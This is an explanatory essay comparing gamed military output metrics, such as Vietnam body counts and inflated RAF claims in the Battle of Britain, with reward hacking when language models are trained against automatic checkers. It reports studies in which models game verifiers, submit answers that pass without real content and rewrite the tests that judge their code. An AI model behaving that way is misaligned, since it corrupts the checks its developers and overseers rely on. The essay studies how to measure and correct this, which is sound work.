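# Gamed military output metrics and their lessons for outcome-verified rewards in reinforcement learning

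## Background: rewards for checked results in armies, factories and AI training

Many organisations reward results instead of effort. Armies have rewarded units for enemy dead and pilots for aircraft shot down, and planned economies have paid factory managers for tonnes produced. AI developers now train language models in a similar way. The model writes an answer, a program checks it, and training makes answers like the accepted ones more likely. All these schemes depend on how well the check matches what its designers wanted. If it accepts something else, the people or models pursuing the reward may gradually shift to producing that instead.

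Norman Schwarzkopf, the American general known for the 1991 Gulf War, saw a simple case of this as a lieutenant colonel in Vietnam. After a battle, people would radio him to ask for his body count, the number of enemy dead. When he said he did not know, they told him to "make one up" because they had to report a figure. He described the calls in an interview with Life magazine, which Deseret News reported in *Schwarzkopf Says Body Counts Used in Vietnam Were a Big Lie*.

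In AI training, a program reports the result instead of a person on the radio. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its model problems from programming competitions, ran the model's code against a fixed set of tests, and rewarded code that passed. This is a far better check than a radio call because the code has to run. But code can pass every test and still fail on an input the test writers left out, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

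### Claims, checkers and two kinds of error

A *claim* is a report that someone has achieved a rewarded result, such as a kill, a tonne produced or a solved task. The *checker* is the person, rule or program that accepts or rejects the claim; AI papers call it a verifier. The *true outcome* is what the scheme's designer wanted, which may differ from what the checker accepts. A checker can err by accepting a false claim or by rejecting a true one.

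| | True outcome present | True outcome absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Checker accepts** | Correct acceptance: the code works and passes its tests | *Wrongly accepted claim*: the officer invented the number; the code passes its tests but fails on other inputs |
| **Checker rejects** | *Wrongly rejected claim*: the enemy carried the body away, so headquarters refuses the kill; the model answers 0.5 where the answer key has 1/2 | Correct rejection: the code does not work and fails its tests |

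Statisticians call a wrongly accepted claim a false positive and a wrongly rejected one a false negative. How often each occurs depends heavily on the checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison on a standard set of maths problems. A rule that matched answers against a key produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives. A language model doing the same job produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

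The designer of a reward scheme worries about *exploitable errors*, mistakes that the rewarded party can learn to trigger on purpose. The usual safeguard is an *audit*, in which someone who gains nothing from the accepted claims checks some of them a second time, against the true outcome. Schwarzkopf's callers could not have served as auditors because they needed a figure for their own reports.

### How a model learns from checked answers

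Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. It changes the *policy*, the model's current way of choosing what to output. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can give many different answers to one question. In each round of training, the policy samples a group of answers to the same question, and the checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that answers with more than the group's average reward become more probable and the rest less probable. The next round uses the adjusted policy.

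DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), measures how far an answer beats its group by a quantity called the advantage. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. Suppose the checker accepts 4 of them. The mean is then 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the checker accepts only one answer, that answer has an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen have −0.26. A rare success gets a strong push. So does a rare trick, because the formula contains the checker's verdict and nothing else about the answer.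 When the checker accepts all sixteen or none, every answer equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the question.

Two brakes keep the process stable. The algorithm limits how far one batch of answers can shift the policy, and it subtracts a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference copy of the model. Neither brake contains any information about whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues express the point as a sum. Apart from such penalties, training maximises the probability of acceptance,

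$$p_{\text{accepted}} = p_{\text{correct and accepted}} + p_{\text{wrongly accepted}}$$

and an increase in either term on the right raises the total by the same amount.

The common name for this approach, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which introduced it for the last training stage of a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores answers with a second model that has learned people's preferences. Lambert and colleagues replaced that model with a checking function that gave 10 points for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. About half of their 29,946 prompts were school and competition maths problems, and the rest were instructions with a constraint that a program can test. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, compares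 an answer's score with a separate value model's prediction instead of a group average. They did not present the idea as new, since other researchers had already rewarded models for matching maths answers and for code that ran correctly.

DeepSeek-R1 made the approach famous in 2025. Guo and colleagues trained a first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by rewarding correct answers and use of a required format, without any worked examples of human reasoning. Its accuracy on a 2024 American competition maths exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The run used 512 checked answers at each of 10,400 training steps, more than five million in total. The team did not use learned reward models in its maths and code training because it had seen policies hack such models in long runs.

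Gupta and Joshi write that the method now underlies most open reasoning models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions and games as fields where answers can be checked automatically, and developers have since extended the method to other fields. *UI-Mate* (2026) applies it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each task needs its own checking program, which must return 0 on the starting state and 1 on a finished one. The developers separately test whether the program matches the instruction, since a checker can meet both conditions and still accept a wrong result. In *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), which covers questions about driving scenes, the checker tests the chosen option and the format of the reply but not which camera images support the answer, so a lucky guess gets the same reward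 as a careful reading. Tasks in medicine and open-ended writing often have no answer key, and the checker is then usually another language model with a list of criteria.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

In 1975, writing about monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down when the authorities start using it for control. The better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, a headquarters may learn something about a battle from a body count as long as nobody's promotion depends on it. The psychologist Donald Campbell, also in the 1970s, added that pressure on an indicator corrupts the activity it is meant to monitor. By his reasoning, rewarding body counts would distort the conduct of the war as well as the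 statistics. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the law covers several distinct mechanisms.

The usual term in AI is *reward hacking*, which means gaining more measured reward while the true outcome gets worse or while the model bypasses it. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same definition in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Stricter definitions can disagree about whether a given case is reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) gave the first formal one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a measured reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and show that very few rewards meet this condition. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as having occurred if the trained policy does worse on the true reward than the policy it started from.

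A model might truly solve 40% of its tasks before training, 60% halfway through and 50% at the end, while the share of answers that pass the check rises throughout. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, this is not reward hacking, because the model ends up solving more tasks than it did before training. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the second half of training proves the reward hackable, because the pass rate rises while the true solve rate falls. The broad definition also covers the second half, as well as a case that both formal definitions can miss, in which the measured reward rises and the true outcome stays the same. Schwarzkopf's invented figures are an example of that case, since inventing them caused no deaths and prevented none.

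### Four ways a scheme can fail

Reward schemes fail in different ways, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, warns against combining different mechanisms of reward hacking into a single rate. A useful way to compare soldiers, factories and models is to ask what actual result, if any, supports the accepted claim.

In a *false report*, the claimed result doesn't exist, as with a made-up body count. The AI counterpart is an answer that passes the check despite having no content. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which language models acting as judges approved a reply consisting of a single colon.

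A *manufactured outcome* is a real event staged to pass a check. Colombian soldiers, for example, murdered civilians and presented the bodies as guerrillas killed in combat. Colombians call these killings "falsos positivos" (false positives), not to be confused with the statistical term. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparatively harmless AI example. Models were asked to find the rule that decides which toy trains go east, such as that eastbound trains carry a red car. Some models listed the eastbound trains one by one and submitted the list as their rule. The list passed because the checker compared only the labels.

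Which of these two failures occurred can depend on motive, which is hard to establish afterwards. Type Investigations (2008) tied mass killings of civilians in the Mekong Delta to the American command's drive for a high body count. A unit that kills civilians to raise its body count has manufactured an outcome, whereas one that kills them for some other reason and then reports them as guerrillas has filed a false report about real deaths.

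A claim can also be honest but worthless because the rule rewarded the wrong thing. This is the *true result that serves no purpose*. A factory with a target in tonnes can meet it by making its goods heavier than any customer needs. In AI, the proof checker Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi report an audit that found empty statements among the tasks in formal-proof benchmarks. In discussing AI judges, they add that a more accurate judge corrects wrong verdicts but does nothing for wrong criteria.

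The last failure is the *corrupted checker*, where the pressure falls on whoever does the checking. *The War in Numbers* recounts that in October 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau used the kind of statistics the Pentagon favoured to show that the war in Vietnam was going badly. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, asked the Secretary of State to ensure that this did not happen again. AI models cannot pressure a colleague, but those with access to the files can rewrite the tests used to judge their code, and Helff and colleagues list several earlier studies in which models did so.

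### What kinds of evidence exist

A record of accepted claims is not enough to identify which of them are false. Moya and colleagues prove this for AI training under a fixed checker: the complete record of questions, answers and verdicts looks the same whether or not it contains wrongly accepted answers, so no monitoring program that reads only this record can detect them. Historians have the same problem and need a second source. For air combat, they have the enemy's loss records and the wreckage. For other schemes, they have surveys of officers, archives that opened decades later, statistical traces, and the findings of courts and journalists. These sources vary a good deal in strength. Schwarzkopf's recollection is first-hand and against his own interest, so it is good evidence that officers invented figures. However, it comes from one man some twenty years after the fact, and it does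 not show what share of the total was invented.

Unlike historians, AI researchers can repeat a process with one thing changed. Helff and colleagues trained two identical models, varying only the checker. One checker accepted any answer with the right labels. The other renamed the trains in the puzzle before testing the submitted rule, so a general rule still passed but a list of trains and their labels failed. Only the model trained with the first checker developed a growing gap between the reward it received and the reward it would have received under the stricter test. This is direct evidence that the weaker checker caused the gap, although it comes from a single kind of logic puzzle.

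No war offers such a comparison, which is one reason a historical analogy proves little about AI by itself. Another is that the known cases probably overstate how often reward schemes fail, because schemes that ended in massacre or scandal led to inquiries and books, while a bonus system that worked tolerably well may have left only a ledger.

Rewards also affect soldiers and AI policies through different mechanisms. According to Guernica's *Anything That Moves*, units in Vietnam with low body counts got fewer comforts and fewer helicopter rides, and one officer kept his patrol in the field because he did not dare return without a body or a prisoner. These men acted out of fear, ambition and a desire for comfort, and conscience or the risk of a court martial could hold them back. Training shifts a policy towards whatever the checker has accepted, without the policy needing a motive. The policy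 can learn a trick only if it first happens to produce it, but over millions of attempts it may come upon tricks that no soldier would have thought of. An officer who collects body counts may also want them high to advance his own career, an incentive that a set of tests lacks.

History can suggest weak points in a check that experiments on models can then look for. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) partly connects the two. In its experiments, models trained by reinforcement learning in regulated settings learned to exploit gaps in rules written for people. The experimental record is still narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use models from the Chinese Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Agents that carry out long tasks with tools are in the position that most resembles that of a military unit in the field.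 For these agents, the survey found audits of the checkers but no study of how the checkers' errors affect training.

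## Theory: when paying for a measured result goes wrong

People find out what earns a reward and then do it, or appear to do it, while neglecting work that earns nothing. Kerr (1995) makes this point in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an update of a 1975 article, and collects examples. An American insurance company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, so it counted returned cheques and letters of complaint. New employees soon learned the rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" because customers complained about underpayments but not overpayments.

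Kerr also compares the incentives of American soldiers in the Second World War and Vietnam. In the Second World War, soldiers went home when the war was won, so obeying an order to attack brought them closer to going home. In Vietnam, they went home when their tour of duty ended, whatever happened in the war, so avoiding combat became the sensible choice. Kerr blames such reward schemes partly on managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and partly on some parts of a job being easier to see than others.

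These cases are anecdotes, and some have other explanations. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned $325 for finding a person mentally incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent. Of the 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees may have caused this, but families may also have gone to court only in clear cases, and Kerr gives no figure for a county that paid the same fee either way.

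### Effort moves to the measured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modeled the idea mathematically in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their main example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or higher-order thinking. Opponents of such pay argued that a fixed salary would be better, and the model shows when they are right.

The teacher divides effort between a measured task (1) and an unmeasured task (2). Pay consists of a fixed sum plus a bonus rate $\alpha_1$ multiplied by the measured result, which equals the effort on task 1 plus random noise. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some useful work without any bonus, because work is pleasant up to a point. The bonus rate that makes employer and teacher jointly best off is

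$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\,(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22})}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. The $C$ terms are second derivatives of the teacher's personal cost of effort, and the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is the amount of unmeasured work the teacher drops for each extra unit of measured work. The numerator is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator lowers the bonus when the measurement is noisy ($\sigma_1^2$) and the teacher dislikes risk ($r$), as in older models with a single task.

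For example, suppose the measurement has no noise and the teacher's cost is $\tfrac12 t_1^2 + \tfrac12 t_2^2 + \tfrac12 t_1 t_2 - 6t_1 - 6t_2$, where $t_1$ is effort on test preparation and $t_2$ is effort on other teaching. Each extra unit of test preparation then displaces half a unit of other teaching. Suppose also that a unit of test preparation is worth 1 to the school and a unit of other teaching is worth 3.

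| Bonus rate | Effort on measured task | Effort on unmeasured task | Total value to the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 15 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 14 |

With the largest bonus, the measured result doubles, but the school is worse off even before it pays the bonus. The formula gives a best bonus rate of 1 − 3 × ½ = −0.5, so the school should, if anything, pay slightly less when test results improve. It would be zero if other teaching were worth 2 instead of 3, and 0.5 if both tasks were worth 1.

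Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result for a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and the job is worthless without that attention. A fixed fee then beats any bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The builder finds an hour of either task equally hard, so even a small bonus for speed gives him a reason to spend every hour on speed.

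The employer can also change the job instead of the pay. In the model, the employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the harder-to-measure tasks to another, with weaker incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom support this with studies in which electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople, instead of using independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. But the firms chose their own arrangements and may have had other reasons.

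The model predicts that an infantry unit rewarded by body count will put less effort into anything headquarters does not count, such as protecting villagers. The advice to pay a fixed wage does not carry over to AI training, because a policy learns nothing from equal rewards. A developer who distrusts a check has to improve it, supplement it or forgo the training that relies on it.

In these examples nobody lies, and the measured result rises because someone did more of the measured work. In practice, people paid for results can also hide what they are capable of or report work they never did. The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a bonus formula for Soviet managers that addresses the first problem. Stopping false reports usually takes an audit.

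### The arithmetic of audits

Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds 20% of the time and earns 1 point when it does. A cheat always passes the first check, but an auditor then examines 25% of accepted claims and never makes a mistake. If a caught cheat scores 0, cheating earns 0.75 points on average, almost four times the 0.20 that honest work earns.

To reverse this, the designer has to deduct something from those caught. If a caught cheat scores $-L$, honesty pays better when

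$$0.75 - 0.25L < 0.20, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad L > 2.2$$

For an audit rate $a$ and an honest success rate $s$, the penalty must exceed $(1 - a - s)/a$ to deter cheating. If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, auditing 10% of claims requires a penalty above 7, auditing 25% requires one above 2.2, and auditing half requires one above 0.6. No penalty is needed if more than 80% of claims are audited. Harder tasks require larger penalties. At a 25% audit rate, the threshold rises from 2.2 to 2.8 if honest attempts succeed only 5% of the time. With the success rate back at 20%, an auditor who recognises only half the cheats examined raises the threshold to 5.4, while one who wrongly condemns one in ten audited honest successes raises it only to about 2.27.

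The same numbers affect people and trained policies differently. A person can respond to an announced audit before anyone has been caught, and may overestimate the risk of being caught or fear disgrace more than the fine. Some people would not cheat even without an audit. Kerr concedes that some soldiers are patriotic and some employees care about their work without formal rewards, and calls the employer in such cases "only a fortunate bystander". For these reasons, a weak audit can work better than the arithmetic suggests. It can also work worse, because people can learn which claims the auditor tends to pick.

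A penalty changes a policy in training only after the policy has cheated, the auditor has caught the cheat, and the algorithm has used the resulting score, so the threat of a penalty has no effect by itself. Until then, each undetected cheat makes cheating more probable. With a 25% audit rate, a single cheat goes undetected three times out of four.

The GRPO algorithm complicates this because it calculates an answer's advantage by dividing the difference between its reward and the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose a group of 16 answers contains one cheat, and three of the 15 honest attempts succeed. If the auditor skips the cheat, its advantage is +1.73. If the auditor catches it, its advantage cannot fall below −3.87 however large the penalty, since a larger penalty also increases the standard deviation. With a 25% chance of being caught, the cheat's average advantage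 is at least 0.75 × 1.73 − 0.25 × 3.87 = +0.33. No penalty would discourage this cheat, and cheating could spread until several cheats share a group and the limit matters less. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi mention, omits the division by the standard deviation, so the penalty threshold of 2.2 applies again.

### Random errors and the index J

The audit example assumes a cheat that always works. Many mistakes by a checker are closer to accidents, and a single number can summarise their effect. Let the wrongly accepted rate be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and the wrongly rejected rate the share of correct answers that it refuses. Then

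$$J = 1 - (\text{wrongly accepted rate}) - (\text{wrongly rejected rate})$$

Statisticians call this Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate. In the comparison of maths checkers that Gupta and Joshi cite, $J$ is about 0.90 for the rule that matched answers against a key and about 0.50 for the language model doing the same job.

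Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what $J$ does to training with GRPO. A correct answer earns on average 1 minus the wrongly rejected rate, while a wrong answer earns the wrongly accepted rate. The gap between them is exactly $J$. Let $w$ be the probability that the policy answers a question wrongly. In the simplest version of their analysis, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, $w$ changes over time as

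$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,w^2(1-w)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive or zero, so the sign of $J$ decides the direction. Wrong answers die out when $J$ is above zero, stay where they are when it is zero, and take over when it is below zero. Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate": random errors slow learning without changing where it ends. By their estimate, training with $J = 0.5$ takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect checker. The equation also implies that a model which never answers a question correctly stays that way, because training has no correct answer to reinforce.

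They tested this on Python programming problems with a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, which solved about 12.8% of the validation problems before training. They checked each program with a set of tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 training steps.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Problems solved at first attempt after training |
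|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear. The claim about the final result is less certain, because training stopped while the noisier runs were still behind, and Rad and colleagues take no position on the long run. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly severe for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models may have written longer answers, which the training software cut off and scored as 0, pushing $J$ down further. At $J = 0.3$, wrong acceptances did more damage than wrong rejections, although the late-stage formula in the same analysis favours checkers that never reject a correct answer.

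Final accuracy can suffer too. When training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, Rad and colleagues' own equations give an end point that depends on $J$. Gupta and Joshi also list experiments that fit the theory poorly. One Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths test when trained with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But one of Meta's Llama models collapsed with 30% flipped, although $J$ was still 0.4.

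The analysis also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. All wrong answers must then be equally likely to be accepted, which leaves the policy nothing to learn about the errors. Exploitable errors break this assumption. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones, and those 2% all contain a particular phrase. Its $J$ is 0.98 before training, but falls to 0 once the policy has learned to put the phrase in every wrong answer, because the checker then accepts them all. The equation allows $J$ to change during training, but it cannot predict such a change from an error rate measured beforehand.

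### When reward rises and correctness falls

Moya and colleagues study errors that stay attached to particular answers. In their model the checker never changes and never rejects a correct answer, and the policy improves in infinitely small, exact steps. Let $p$ be the share of answers that the checker accepts and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$. More acceptances raise it and a growing wrong share lowers it, so correctness falls whenever

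$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot means the rate of change. They prove that training produces reward hacking in Skalse and colleagues' sense exactly when this holds at some moment.

For example, suppose the checker accepts 60% of a model's answers and 30% of those are wrong, so that 42% of all answers are correct. Training then raises acceptance to 80%. If 40% of the accepted answers are now wrong, the share of correct answers has risen to 48%, but if 55% are wrong, it has fallen to 36%. The checker records the same increase, from 60% to 80%, in both cases.

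Moya and colleagues also derive when the wrong share grows at all:

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Each $\bar s$ is the average direction in which to change the model's parameters to make one group of answers (wrongly accepted $H$, correct $G$ or rejected $N$) more probable. The term with $q$ is never negative. It arises because wrongly accepted answers supply part of the training signal, and a larger part as they become more common. The other term measures a side effect of learning from correct answers. It is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. If it is negative, it can outweigh the $q$ term, and the wrong share then shrinks.

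The result therefore depends heavily on the share of the model's accepted answers that are wrong at the start. In simulations on an artificial task, correctness rose throughout when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%. A checker that worked well with one model may harm another that already uses the trick more often.

### Why the checker's record is not enough

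The training record alone cannot reveal wrongly accepted answers. Suppose two hypothetical training runs use the same model, questions, checker and random choices, but every accepted answer is correct in the first run and some are wrong in the second. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so the algorithm makes the same changes and the records are identical. A monitoring program that reads only the record must raise the alarm in both runs or in neither, so it is wrong about one of them.

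Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong isn't enough to identify which ones. Moya and colleagues construct two worlds in which every accepted answer that is correct in one is wrong in the other. Both worlds contain wrongly accepted answers and produce the same record, so any judgement about whether a particular answer is correct is mistaken in one of them. No adjustment based on the record can guarantee fewer wrongly accepted answers without losing correct ones, because an adjustment that works in one world does the opposite in the other. This limit also applies to the penalty for moving away from a reference model.

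The result concerns guarantees, and outside knowledge can still help. A headquarters that knows an enemy battalion had 400 men can reject a report of 600 dead without visiting the battlefield. A developer who knows that a real solution must contain a general rule can look for answers that lack one. Such knowledge rules out some of the possible worlds, as does an audit.

### Correcting training with audits

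Moya and colleagues use audits to correct training. The simplest approach changes the model's parameters to make audited wrong answers less probable. Because all answers depend on the same parameters, this can also make correct answers less probable. The *projected audit correction* therefore first removes any part of the change that would speed up or slow down the growth in acceptance at that moment. Accepted answers are either correct or wrongly accepted, so if the correction lowers the probability of wrongly accepted answers, it raises the probability of correct ones by the same amount.

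They prove that this reduces the wrong share and raises correctness whenever the correction is stronger than the pull towards wrong answers. If it stays strong enough for a whole period of training, the wrong share at time $t$ obeys

$$q(t) \le e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\,q(0) + \frac{D}{4\lambda\kappa}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda\kappa t}\right)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength the designer chooses, $\kappa$ measures how effective the correction is, and $D$ is an upper limit on the pull towards wrong answers. The starting share fades away, but a remainder persists as long as the pull does.

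The proof's assumptions are demanding. The audits must cover every kind of wrong answer the policy gives and must always be right, and the correction must not weaken as the policy changes. The checker must also accept every correct answer. If it rejects some, the policy might stop giving them, and total correctness could fall even as wrongly accepted answers disappear. Partial auditing can work, but the proof does not guarantee it.

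To handle partial audits, Moya and colleagues audit a random sample of accepted answers and give each caught error more weight. When they audit a quarter of the answers, each caught error counts four times, for itself and for three that the audits missed. If a designer subtracted those four points from the reward of 1, a caught cheat would score −3, a larger penalty than the 2.2 needed in the earlier example. Their method instead applies the correction separately from the GRPO step, so dividing by the standard deviation does not limit the penalty as described above.

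The researchers tested it on Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits from a given table, to produce a twelve-digit answer. The checker read only the last two digits. Each question included a hint that ended correctly but was wrong earlier on, so a model that copied the hint always passed. The researchers first trained the model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers with a wrong ending. After this training, the checker accepted 69.5% of the model's answers, but only 30.5% of all its answers were correct. They then ran 20 rounds of GRPO, with 320 answers per run and five runs for each method.

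| Method | Share of accepted answers audited | Answers accepted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO alone | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction | one quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Simple correction | one quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |

The acceptance rates are nearly the same, although one model almost always gives a wrong answer. The projected correction needed about 72 audits per run when a quarter of accepted answers were audited, and about 293 when all of them were. By the end, the simple correction did as well as the projected one. Projection helped mainly early on. With full auditing, correctness after five rounds was 85.0% with projection and 65.6% without it.

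This is good evidence that a modest number of reliable audits can reverse reward hacking once it is under way, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers knew every right answer, so audits took no effort and were never wrong. An auditor of long programs or battlefield reports would have neither advantage. The experiment also did not test how readily a model finds a trick, because the researchers had taught the model to copy the hint and put one in every question.

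### How often claimants find the errors

All these calculations depend on how often claimants discover and use a checker's errors, and no theory predicts it. The audit example's 20% success rate and its assumption that the cheat always works are invented, as is the cost function in the teaching example. Gupta and Joshi point out that a checker's error rate on a fixed set of answers may understate how often a policy in training produces exploitable errors, and that nobody has yet measured this directly.

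The risk from a flaw in a checker depends partly on how often the model happens on a trick that exploits it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from more than five million checked answers. In a run of that size, a trick that turned up by chance once in 10,000 answers would have appeared about 500 times, each time with a chance of being rewarded. A trick that turned up once in 100 million answers would have had only about a 5% chance of appearing at all, so the same flaw could have gone unnoticed.

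## Claims compared with enemy records and wreckage

For some wartime counts, historians can work out how often the checker was wrong. After the fighting, they compare the number of enemy aircraft that an air force's pilots claimed to have destroyed with the losses the enemy recorded for its own use. Such records tend to be fairly reliable because an air force has to know how many aircraft and crews to replace. Public statements are much less useful. According to *Battle of Britain Enemy Losses* in Hansard, the official record of the British Parliament, the German High Command publicly admitted losing 896 aircraft in that battle, while its own records listed 1,733. Inspectors can also examine wrecks that lie on friendly or captured ground.

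Comparing totals gives only a minimum for the number of false claims. If pilots claim 100 aircraft and the enemy lost 60, at least 40 claims are wrong. More are wrong if no pilot claimed some of the 60, as can happen when aircraft crash by accident. *Luftwaffe Losses in the Battle of Britain*, a table compiled from a history of the battle, lists 113 German bombers destroyed in July 1940, 76 by enemy action and 37 by other causes.

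### The Battle of Britain

In the summer and autumn of 1940 the German air force, the Luftwaffe, tried to defeat the Royal Air Force (RAF) so that Germany could invade Britain. In 1947 the British air minister, Philip Noel-Baker, gave Parliament the RAF's wartime claims and the German figures side by side.

| Phase of the battle | German aircraft claimed destroyed | German aircraft recorded destroyed | Claims per loss |
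|---|---|---|---|
| 10 July – 7 August | 188 | 192 | 0.98 |
| 8 – 23 August | 755 | 403 | 1.87 |
| 24 August – 6 September | 643 | 378 | 1.70 |
| 7 – 30 September | 846 | 435 | 1.94 |
| 1 – 31 October | 260 | 325 | 0.80 |
| Whole battle | 2,692 | 1,733 | 1.55 |

(Hansard's online text has 430 losses for 8–23 August, but the column adds up to its stated total only with 403.)

At least 959 of the 2,692 claims, or 36%, were therefore wrong. Damaged aircraft cannot explain the whole gap, since the Germans recorded only 643 of them. Claims far exceeded losses when the fighting was heavy. In the quieter opening and closing phases, the Germans lost more aircraft than the RAF claimed. Noel-Baker attributed these losses to the RAF, but if the German totals include accidents, the pilots' claims were less conservative than they appear.

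On 15 September, which Britain now commemorates as Battle of Britain Day, the defenders claimed to have destroyed 185 German aircraft. The historian Alfred Price puts German losses at 56, plus three aircraft that got home damaged beyond repair, which means the defenders claimed more than three aircraft for every one lost.

### One bomber, nine victories

The RAF checked its pilots' claims. Sir Archibald Sinclair, the air minister during the Battle of Britain, described the procedure in an answer printed in Hansard (1940). An aircraft counted as "certainly destroyed" only if someone had seen it hit the ground or the sea, break up in the air or go down in flames. If it had left the fight in a state that made its loss likely, it was "probably destroyed". If its engines had stopped or parts had come off, it was "damaged". An intelligence officer questioned the returning pilots, and questioned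 them again if he had doubts. Official announcements included only aircraft classed as "certainly destroyed".

This procedure tested whether a pilot had good reason to think an aircraft was lost, but not whether another pilot had already claimed it. On 15 September a Dornier bomber crashed in front of Victoria Station in London, and nine pilots from five squadrons claimed it. The RAF Museum's *Citizen Airman 2* explains that the intelligence officers allowed all nine claims and passed them to group headquarters, where staff logged nine separate victories.

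This could happen without anyone lying. Several fighters had attacked the bomber, and its surviving crew had already bailed out when Sergeant Ray Holmes, out of ammunition, flew his Hurricane into it and cut off its tail. A list of wrecks would have exposed the error, because this was the only bomber to crash within 20 miles of central London during the noon attack. But two officers had to collate every claim submitted by seven in the evening in time for the BBC to broadcast the total at nine.

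Pilots also mistook damage for destruction. They had orders not to follow a damaged aircraft down, and some German pilots escaped by diving steeply, trailing black smoke, and levelling out near the ground. A gun camera only partly solves this problem. It films while a fighter's guns are firing, so it records hits but seldom the crash. An aircraft could also keep flying after many hits. One Dornier returned to France on 15 September with more than 200 bullet holes, although it never flew again.

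Sinclair told Parliament that the reports probably understated German losses. He argued that many "probable" and "damaged" aircraft never got home, and that pilots who failed to return could not make claims. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding, who commanded the RAF's fighters, made a similar argument in a despatch that The London Gazette (1946) published. He accepted that two pilots might unknowingly fire at the same aircraft, but thought that uncounted losses would balance the extra claims. He called his figures "an honest approximation". The two errors roughly cancelled out in the first phase of the battle, but came nowhere near doing so in the three heaviest phases.

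### Large formations and double counting

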